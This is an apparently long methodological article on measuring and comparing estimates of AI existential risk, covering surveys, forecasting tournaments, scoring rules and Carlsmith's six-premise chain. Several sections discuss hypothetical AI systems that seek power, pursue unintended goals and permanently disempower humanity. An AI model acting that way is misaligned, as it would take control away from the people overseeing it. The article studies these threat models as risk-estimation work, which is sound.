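
A predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 90%. To see what the 23% could mean, let p be a panellist's probability that progress will be rapid, a the share of the panel she expects to vote "rapid" if it is, and b the share she expects to vote "rapid" if it isn't. The share she expects overall is

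p × a + (1 − p) × b

If she expects everyone to vote correctly, then a is 1, b is 0 and her 23% means a 23% chance. But if she expects a fifth of the panel to be wrong either way, then a is 0.8, b is 0.2 and her 23% means that p is 5%, since 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23. FRI didn't ask for a and b, so nobody can recover the panellists' probabilities from their answers.

The first report also left out the words "best match". Each scenario combined many detailed predictions, and the rapid one included prize-worthy novels written by AI and new cures for cancer. A scenario can be the closest of three even if several of its details never happen, so the chance that it is the best match can be much higher than the chance that it comes true in full.

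After readers pointed out the problems, FRI corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The numbers stayed the same, but they can no longer be plugged into a calculation of risk. A company that used the first version and assumed a 10% risk of catastrophe under rapid progress would have counted 2.3 percentage points of risk from that scenario, when the right figure for the panellist whose p was 5% is 0.5.

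Managers can make the same mistake with a staff survey if they ask "How many of your colleagues think AI will cause a catastrophe?" and treat the average answer as the staff's estimate of the risk. The question is still useful for finding out whether the teams understand each other, as long as the managers also ask respondents for their own view in a separate question.

### A survey before and after a talk at Harvard

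*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a book event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

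The risk question used AI Impacts' wording about extinction or disempowerment, with two changes. It asked respondents to assume that AI companies would go ahead "largely unimpeded by external intervention", and to choose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number. The median answer before the talk was 40–60%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers.

That comparison is weak evidence of whether the public is more worried than researchers. People who attend an event with that title are likely to be worried already, and 47% of the matched respondents said they had heard a great deal about the subject or knew it at expert level. The added assumption also rules out government action, which some respondents may have counted on to reduce the risk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both problems.

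The ranges may have raised the answers further:

| Range | Label on the form | Value used for averages |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | Unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | Possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | Roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | More likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | Very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | Near certain | 97.5% |

Five of the seven ranges lie above 20%, and the middle one, around 50%, is an easy choice for anyone who has no idea. People choosing at random would average 50% on this scale, and the audience's average before the talk was 50.5%. The audience almost certainly wasn't choosing at random, since 93% of them also agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But if some of them were, we couldn't tell from their answers on this scale. The scale also can't distinguish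 4% from 0.001%, so it would be of little use at a company whose capabilities team mostly answers below 5%.

Both surveys used the same form, so the change between them is more informative than the level. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, six moved down and 54 gave the same answer. The reported median rose about three times as much as the average, from 50% to 70%, because a median on this scale can only move a whole range at a time.

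Newcomers' answers moved most: of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Among the ten self-described experts, two moved down and none moved up, which could easily be chance. There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even when answering anonymously, so Kestin and Soares's results don't show how much of the rise came from good arguments. Still, a safety team that hands out a questionnaire at the end of its own briefing should expect higher answers than it would have got beforehand, especially from colleagues who are new to the subject. A capabilities team that surveys people after demonstrating its best safeguards may well get lower ones.

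### Rules for writing the question

These results support a few rules for a company that wants to compare its teams:

- Give every respondent the same question, and collect the answers before any briefing.
- Ask for an exact number, allow decimals and show it back as odds. Someone who types 0.5% should see "1 in 200" and have a chance to change it. Leave out examples of other risks, or spread them evenly from common events to very rare ones.
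- Ask for the total before listing any routes to catastrophe. If a list follows, include reasons why things might go well, then let people revise the total and keep both versions.
- Don't use ranges unless there is no alternative. If there isn't, divide the low end finely, for example at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%.
- Offer "I have no estimate" as an answer, and report how many people on each team chose it.
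- Ask for people's own probabilities separately from their guesses about what others think, and quote the exact question whenever reporting the answers.

A company can't remove every wording effect, but some are small enough to accept. The medians for AI Impacts' versions of the extinction question, for example, were within a factor of two of each other. The company can test how much its own wording matters by writing two reasonable versions of a question and giving each to a random half of each team. If the two halves of one team differ as much as the two teams do, the gap between the teams is weak evidence that they disagree about AI.

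## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

A survey records people's first answers and gives them little reason to improve them. In a forecasting tournament, participants read each other's reasoning, revise their estimates and can win money for accuracy or good arguments. If two groups still disagree after months of this, hasty answers are less likely to be the cause.

### The 2022 tournament

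FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as coming from two groups with distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future. One group was superforecasters, and the other was 80 experts who had studied a particular hazard or long-run risks in general, including 32 who specialised in AI.

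The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. FRI next merged superforecaster teams with expert teams so that the two groups could argue with each other. Finally, participants read summaries of another team's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for long-run ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the prize money was for persuading others, correctly forecasting smaller events such as a limited nuclear exchange, or guessing what other participants would say, rather than for predicting extinction.

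The final median estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, a factor of about 8 in odds. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, gives the figures for extinction from any cause as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, though he later repeats them as if they were for AI alone. For a catastrophe from any cause that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. In relative terms, the groups were much closer on catastrophe than on extinction.

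The two groups also agreed fairly well on questions with historical precedent. Astral Codex Ten points out that they gave similar forecasts for global warming and for how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about events without precedent, such as engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes. A company could ask its safety and capabilities teams similar questions with historical precedent as a control. If the teams agree on those but disagree about AI, general differences in forecasting habits probably don't explain the disagreement.

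### Why the groups stayed apart

Four months of discussion hardly moved either group towards the other. Karger and colleagues think the search for confirming evidence, mentioned earlier, would help explain this. Someone who thinks their view is widely shared also has less reason to doubt it, and the researchers add that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

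Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, blames the tournament's design. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says participants' efforts to persuade each other were spread over 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to work on at least 15. He would rather have concentrated on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. He referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

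McCluskey guesses that about half the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI will be this century. When FRI asked participants in a follow-up question to assume AGI by 2070, the gap between the groups' medians shrank by only about a sixth on the log-odds scale, which suggests a smaller share. But two people who both assume AGI can still disagree widely about how powerful it will be, so McCluskey may be right even if the groups mostly agreed that AGI would come.

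Fatigue and self-selection probably mattered too. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and some participants later said that written comment threads were a poor way to discuss such a complicated subject. Concern about existential risk is common in the effective altruism movement, and FRI reported that about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

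FRI went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their estimates despite the new evidence. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who was not a participant, changed his estimate more after reading the tournament's results. He lowered his probability of extinction by AI from 33% to 20–25% out of respect for the forecasters, and would have lowered it further if McCluskey's report of their arguments had impressed him. The first figure is his independent impression and the second is his all-things-considered belief, so a company that recorded only one would misunderstand his view.

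### Reciprocal scoring

Proper scoring rules need an outcome to score forecasts against, and extinction forecasts never produce a usable one. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses other people's forecasts instead. The organiser recruits forecasters with good track records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and well informed can best predict its answer by working out the right answer.

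Suppose a company forms two panels, and an engineer on one of them thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 2%. She thinks the other panel's median is equally likely to be 4% or 8%. If the penalty is the squared distance in percentage points, her options look like this.

| Her report | Penalty if the median is 4% | Penalty if the median is 8% | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 36 | 20 |
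| 4% | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 6% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8% | 16 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 2% but expects her colleagues to report 6%. If the scoring rule rewards her for predicting their estimates, she does best by reporting 6%. The rule leads her to report the true risk only if she expects her colleagues to find it.

Karger and colleagues also consider forecasters who care about the truth for its own sake. If a is the weight a forecaster gives to being right and b the weight she gives to the prize, her best report is

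(a × her own estimate + b × the forecast she expects from others) / (a + b)

With a = 1 and b = 3, the engineer would report (2% + 3 × 6%) / 4 = 5%. This problem doesn't arise in the paper's model, because everyone receives unbiased evidence and so each person's best guess of the others' estimates is her own estimate. The model doesn't fit safety and capabilities staff who start from different priors. A safety researcher who estimates 20% and knows that the capabilities team estimates 1% won't expect that team's median to match her own view.

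The rule can also reward laziness. In the paper's example, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable once everyone gives it, because a person who changes alone loses the prize. Only 500 million is stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the serious modelling and that all who do it will reach the same answer. It looks doubtful that forecasters who do the work would agree about AI risk, since the participants in the 2022 tournament worked for months and reached very different answers.

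Private evidence is a further difficulty, because a forecaster who has read something the other group hasn't seen does better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But if the evidence is a confidential test result that only the safety team can open, adding capabilities staff to the other panel won't help. A company using the method should first show both panels the same evidence, and randomly assign people from both teams to each panel.

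The preprint tests the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 its team asked people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. Of the 1,284 people in the analysis, a randomly chosen third competed for $100 prizes for accuracy against the real outcomes. Another third, the reciprocal group, competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of 17 superforecasters. The rest could win only by lottery. On a scale where lower is better, the median error of people's central estimates was −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group.

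Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on central estimates. It did somewhat worse when the researchers also scored the low and high ends of people's forecasts (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03). The superforecasters were the most accurate group, so trying to match them led people towards the truth. Nobody can check whether a panel's forecast of extinction is close to the truth, and if it isn't, reciprocal scoring rewards people for copying the error.

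### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed another way to score unverifiable answers in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer scores well if it turns out more common than people predicted. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

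The rule works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose a company asks its staff whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is at least 10%. Those who privately think so expect 40% of staff to say yes, and the others expect 20%. A worried employee therefore expects 40% to say yes, but she expects most colleagues to have predicted 20%, which would make the average prediction about 26%. If we treat these expectations as certain, each kind of employee expects the following scores from the first part of the rule.

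| Private view | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | +0.42 | −0.17 |
| Below 10% | −0.14 | +0.06 |

Both kinds of people do best by telling the truth, even if they expect to be in the minority. By contrast, reciprocal scoring gives people with unusual views a reason to hide them.

The rule has worked in experiments on what people claim to know. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes studies in which participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise those items, and paying participants by score made them more truthful.

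However, the serum only encourages honesty, so it will not correct a mistaken view that everyone on a team sincerely holds. The theory also assumes a common prior and many respondents. In a team of ten, one person's answer changes the share of the team giving that answer by ten percentage points, so people could affect the result they are trying to predict.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

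By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, finds that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes, taken from FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

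| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

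The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. They aren't independent, because AI models improved faster than expected in general and that could account for all four, so the true factor is probably much smaller. The evidence also concerns how fast AI improves, and someone can predict that correctly and still be wrong about the danger.

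Both the specialists and the superforecasters expected too much progress in climate technology, and the specialists were further off. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. AI specialists also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but in AI the specialists' forecasts were more accurate.

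Forecasters' short-run accuracy offers little help in choosing between a 3% and a 0.38% estimate of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their long-run estimates. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With about 100 forecasters, a correlation below roughly 0.2 would not be significant, so the analysis could have missed small correlations. Nearly everyone also did well on many of the short-run questions, which were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters.

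More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of 9, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09. People who doubt that dramatic events will happen soon gain very little credit each time none does, so a few uneventful years would not vindicate a capabilities team that puts existential risk at 1% against a safety team that puts it at 20%.

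### The expert panel in June 2026

The tournament's forecasts predate ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has collected newer ones through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In that survey, FRI asked for probabilities instead of the predicted votes that had led to its earlier reporting error. The median expert gave the following probabilities of a catastrophe caused by AI, depending on how fast AI progresses up to 2030.

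| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These estimates are for catastrophe, not extinction. A catastrophe is defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which could leave more than seven billion survivors. Extinction would count as a catastrophe, so it can't be the more likely of the two. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for catastrophe was four times their median for extinction. If that ratio held here, a 10% chance of catastrophe would correspond to about a 2.5% chance of extinction, but this panel has different members and answered under different assumptions.

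The figures also aren't an upper bound on the risk of existential catastrophe, because humanity could permanently lose control of its future without mass death. A safety researcher who puts the risk at 20%, including disempowerment, may agree with a panellist who puts the risk of mass death at 10%.

The speed of AI progress may not account for all of the table's fivefold difference in risk, so slowing AI down might not cut the risk to a fifth. Karger and colleagues describe this problem in explaining the reasoning behind reciprocal scoring. They imagine asking forecasters how many people will die of Covid-19 if the government mandates masks and how many if it doesn't. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could still give the higher number for the mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress by 2030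 may also have weak regulation or a fierce race between countries, which could cause part of the extra risk. The panellists did give a causal reason for the difference, which is that faster progress leaves society and policy less time to adapt. To isolate that effect, FRI would have to ask about a specific slowdown that starts immediately, with everything else unchanged.

The panel also forecast a smaller event, after which many people would still be alive to score the forecasts. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. An expert who held both median views would therefore give it about a 15% chance of happening by 2031. Forecasters most often expected the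 harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, so such an event would be better evidence of how reliable AI systems are than of whether they will take over.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Extinction by AI has no reference class (a set of similar past cases, such as an insurer's record of house fires), and people disagree about which past events resemble it. There is also no tested model of how AI would destroy humanity, whereas astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the earth from a well-tested model of how it moves. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and none has the track record on similar questions that would justify trusting it.

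Shendruk takes up the argument in her September 2026 newsletter. She adds that combining experts' forecasts only turns many baseless numbers into one, and that in nearly every group in FRI's tournament, individual estimates for extinction ran from 0% to about 75%. She also claims that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, which is wrong for short-run questions. FRI found its participants far more accurate on those than educated members of the public, who typically did about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. But short-run accuracy had no visible relation to estimates of extinction, so a company can't use it to decide whose estimate to trust, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection stands on that central point.

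Karger claims little more accuracy for the tournament's figures than his critics do. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he says researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the figures could be too high or too low. He defends them because decision-makers rely on forecasts anyway, usually without stating them. Published figures give others something definite to disagree with. He compares them with the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison supports asking the same people repeatedly to see how opinion changes. It gives less support for the figures' accuracy, because economists can check their forecasts against monthly inflation data.

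An invented case illustrates his point about hidden forecasts. Suppose a company would pay $1 billion to remove one percentage point of catastrophic risk, and a proposed safeguard would cut the total risk by a tenth. If the risk is 3%, the safeguard removes 0.3 points and is worth $300 million. If the risk is 0.38%, it is worth $38 million. The company should buy the safeguard on either estimate if it costs $20 million, so the dispute between experts and superforecasters doesn't affect the decision. At $200 million, the decision depends on which group is right, which the tournament can't settle.

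A manager who rejects the $20 million safeguard because all such numbers are guesswork is still making a forecast, since at the company's own valuation the refusal makes sense only if the risk is below 0.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the true figure may lie far outside the range between the two groups, especially given how far a change of format moved the public's median. At a risk of 0.001%, the safeguard would be worth only $100,000. The company can at least make the question easier by asking each team whether the risk is above or below 0.2%, and why. That requires less precision than a point estimate and is directly relevant to the purchase.

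## Breaking the estimate into parts

Participants in a tournament can argue for months without finding out which belief keeps their estimates apart. Decomposition is a way to find it. A forecaster lists steps that together lead to a catastrophe, estimates the probability of each on the supposition that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

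P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposition of AI risk is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. He worries that such a system would seek power if its goals were wrong, because power helps with almost any goal. Each premise in his argument assumes that the earlier ones are true.

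| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
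| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his 5% estimate for cases in which AI seizes power even though one of the premises is false. He leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, such as those caused by people misusing AI, so the estimate doesn't cover all existential risk from AI.

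He treats the numbers as rough. The product ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%. A modest change of mind could produce this rise, since raising each of premises 2 to 5 by ten percentage points gives 10.4%. But the note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell whether he had become more worried about alignment, society's response or timing.

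### Other people's answers to the same questions

Open Philanthropy collected reviews of the report from a dozen people, who gave their own probabilities. Later, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to superforecasters, whose medians in the table date from May 2023. The reviewers' columns cover the 11 who worked with all six premises, although two of them gave no figure for one premise. The last row shows the totals people stated, which may not equal the product of their probabilities for the individual premises.

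| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers' median | Reviewers' range | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timing | 65% | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| 3. Difficulty of alignment | 40% | 58% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | Under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | Under 0.1% to 98% | 40% |
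| Overall | 5% | 2% | 0.00002% to 65% | 1% |

The twelfth reviewer, Nate Soares, used a shorter version and put the risk above 77%.

The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team both gave a total of 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons, so comparing only their totals would miss the disagreement. Wallace gave APS systems a 10% chance of arriving by 2070, and trillion-dollar failures a 95% chance if the first three premises hold. The engineer's estimates for the same two premises were 90% and 10%.

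Averaging their answers premise by premise would also be a mistake. Over the first five premises, Wallace's figures multiply to 1.7% and the engineer's to 3.2%, but the averages of their answers multiply to 7.7%, which is higher than either person's estimate. A company should multiply each person's answers first, then combine the totals. Taking the median for each premise causes the same problem. The reviewers' medians multiply to about 8%, four times their median total, and the superforecasters' multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their median total.

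The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, and the last three much less likely. They expected people to build dangerous AI and then mostly contain it. Carlsmith moved his estimate only a little towards theirs, because he didn't find their written arguments persuasive, was unsure how far to defer to them on long-range questions, and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does.

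### Finding the step that divides two teams

Suppose a safety team and a capabilities team agree on a chain of four steps and fill it in as follows. The values are invented.

| Step, given the ones above it | Safety team | Capabilities team | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AI that can do nearly all human work | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0% |
| The AI has goals its developers didn't intend | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 42% |
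| Nobody corrects this before it gains great power | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 35% |
| Humanity permanently loses control of its future | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 23% |
| Product | 24.3% | 1.8% | 13.5 | 100% |

The ratios multiply to 13.5, so their logarithms add up to the logarithm of 13.5:

ln 13.5 = ln 1 + ln 3 + ln 2.5 + ln 1.8, or 2.60 = 0 + 1.10 + 0.92 + 0.59

Dividing each term by 2.60 gives the shares in the last column. The terms are logarithms of probabilities rather than of odds, because a chain multiplies probabilities.

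Discussion should start with the second step, because time spent on the first would not change either team's total. If the capabilities team accepted 0.6 for the second step, its total would triple to 5.4%, and if the safety team accepted 0.2, its total would fall to 8.1%.

Each step's share of the gap depends on where the teams divide the chain. If they had merged the last two steps, the combined step would account for 58% of the gap and they would start there instead. They should agree on the list of steps before anyone fills in a number, and prefer steps they could usefully discuss in one meeting.

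The same arithmetic works on the real answers. The product of Carlsmith's answers is about 25 times the product of the superforecasters' medians. Premise 5 accounts for 65% of the gap, premise 4 for 30% and premise 6 for 27%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the superforecasters gave higher answers on the first three premises, which narrows the gap by 22%. Agreeing on when powerful AI will arrive would therefore not close the gap. Carlsmith regards premise 6 as largely a question of ethics, where a forecasting record offers little guidance. Without premise 6, Carlsmith's product is 5.4% and the superforecasters' is 0.5%, which is still a factor of 10 apart.

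### The objection to long chains

Some critics think this method can make almost anything look unlikely, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage and so about a 2% chance of winning. After Trump had passed four stages, those figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

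Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably pictured the Trump of 2015 at every later stage, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already won the earlier ones. One forecast chosen after it went wrong can't show how often the method fails, but the mechanism can do a lot of damage. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Considered alone, every step has a 50% chance, and six of those multiply to 1.6%. The true probability that all six happen is

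0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 = 26.6%

A forecaster who conditioned each step properly on the earlier ones would give the first step 50%, the second 82% and each later step about 90%, because each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control. Few people revise their view that much when they are only asked to imagine that the earlier steps have happened.

Yudkowsky adds that people lean towards middling probabilities, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares calculates that if someone gives every step in a chain a 50% probability, multiplying them produces 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares's own estimates were 77% with three steps and 69% with six, and he considers even 77% a bit too low.

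Carlsmith had run a similar test in his appendix. He assigned 65%, 35% and 20% to three premises and got 4.6%, close to the 5.1% he got from six. This is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he was already used to the six-premise version and knew its result.

His main reply is that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that a short chain or a single direct estimate can hide this. He gave Soares the example of someone who wins the lottery and soon afterwards gets hit by lightning while a shark is eating them. In comments on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he agreed that chains can mislead but disagreed that forecasters should stop using them. He suggests finding whatever links the steps and making it a separate step. In the invented case above, the first step would be whether AI is hard to control.

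Soares argued that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage but not capable enough to disempower everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this argument and was considering revising premise 5 to reflect it. Raising the probability of that premise from 40% to 80% would by itself double his overall estimate.

Jeff Kaufman used a long chain of steps to estimate whether cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work, and Yudkowsky cited it as an egregious case of the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that he made each step conditional on the earlier ones and that the approach is probably good in general. He wanted to see more examples of how it performs before anyone called it a fallacy. A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the research behind the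 first superforecasters, who recalled that the top forecasters there used the approach all the time.

### Routes that the chain leaves out

A chain of premises also underestimates the risk if the catastrophe can happen without some of them. Carlsmith says his estimate is a lower bound for this reason. For example, a laboratory might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, even if nobody had a strong incentive to. The reviewer Eli Lifland estimated a 30% probability that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true, and a 35% to 40% probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route.

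Accounting for missing routes often raises an estimate only modestly. In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance estimated how likely various scenarios were, assuming AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The survey described five scenarios, and the median probability for "other scenarios" was 20%. If a fifth of the risk lies outside a list, an estimate of 5% for the listed routes implies a total of 6.25%. Failing to condition the steps on each other can distort an estimate far more, as the jump from 1.6% to 26.6% shows.

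*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how adding up many routes can make the total too high, just as multiplying the steps in a long chain can make it too low. Suppose ten independent routes each have a 0.3% chance, but a researcher who dislikes writing tiny numbers gives each 3%. Her total is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%, when the right answer is about 3%.

Soares suggests writing a chain for survival as well. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, so this chain understates survival just as his own chain understates catastrophe. The two are still useful together because each gives a minimum.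 A person who accepted both 5% for the catastrophe chain and 22.5% for the survival chain would have to put the risk between 5% and 77.5%. With a range that wide, most of the person's uncertainty lies outside both chains, and refining the steps won't help much.

### Checking that the answers fit together

A company can catch some errors by asking for the total probability of catastrophe before it shows anyone the steps. If all the steps together amount to a catastrophe, the total can't be lower than the product of their probabilities, because the chain is only one way for the catastrophe to happen. Suppose the two teams in the four-step example had first stated totals of 20% and 1%. Their products are 24.3% and 1.8%, so both teams' estimates are inconsistent, and each team has to raise its total or lower its probability for at least one step.

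A person's overall estimate can be higher than the product of their answers without being inconsistent, but they should be able to explain the difference. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most worried of the reviewers who used all six premises, gave answers that multiply to 44% but an overall estimate of 65%. He may have seen another 21 percentage points of risk outside the six premises. He may also have thought his probabilities for the premises were too low, since he raised the multiple-stage fallacy in his review. An interviewer could ask him which explanation is right. Good Judgment built this check into its survey by asking the superforecasters whether their product differed from the figure they would have given directly, and in which direction.

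The other check compares the total with the sum over causes. Suppose an engineer gives 4% to AI systems seizing power, 3% to a pandemic designed with AI and 2% to a war that AI sets off, each severe enough to be an existential catastrophe. Her total must be at least 4%, the largest of the three. If these are the only causes, it can't exceed 9%, their sum. If she says 5%, she is consistent only if these catastrophes would mostly happen together, which she probably doesn't believe. It is simpler to have respondents count each catastrophe only under its main cause, with a line for "anything else", because the parts must then add up to the total.

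Neither check shows which figure is wrong. Naming causes tends to raise people's estimates, so the engineer's 9% may be the less accurate of her two answers.

### Tying steps to measured capabilities

Some steps depend on what AI systems can do, which developers already measure. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the non-profit SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyber attack. Each model multiplies four factors:

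expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

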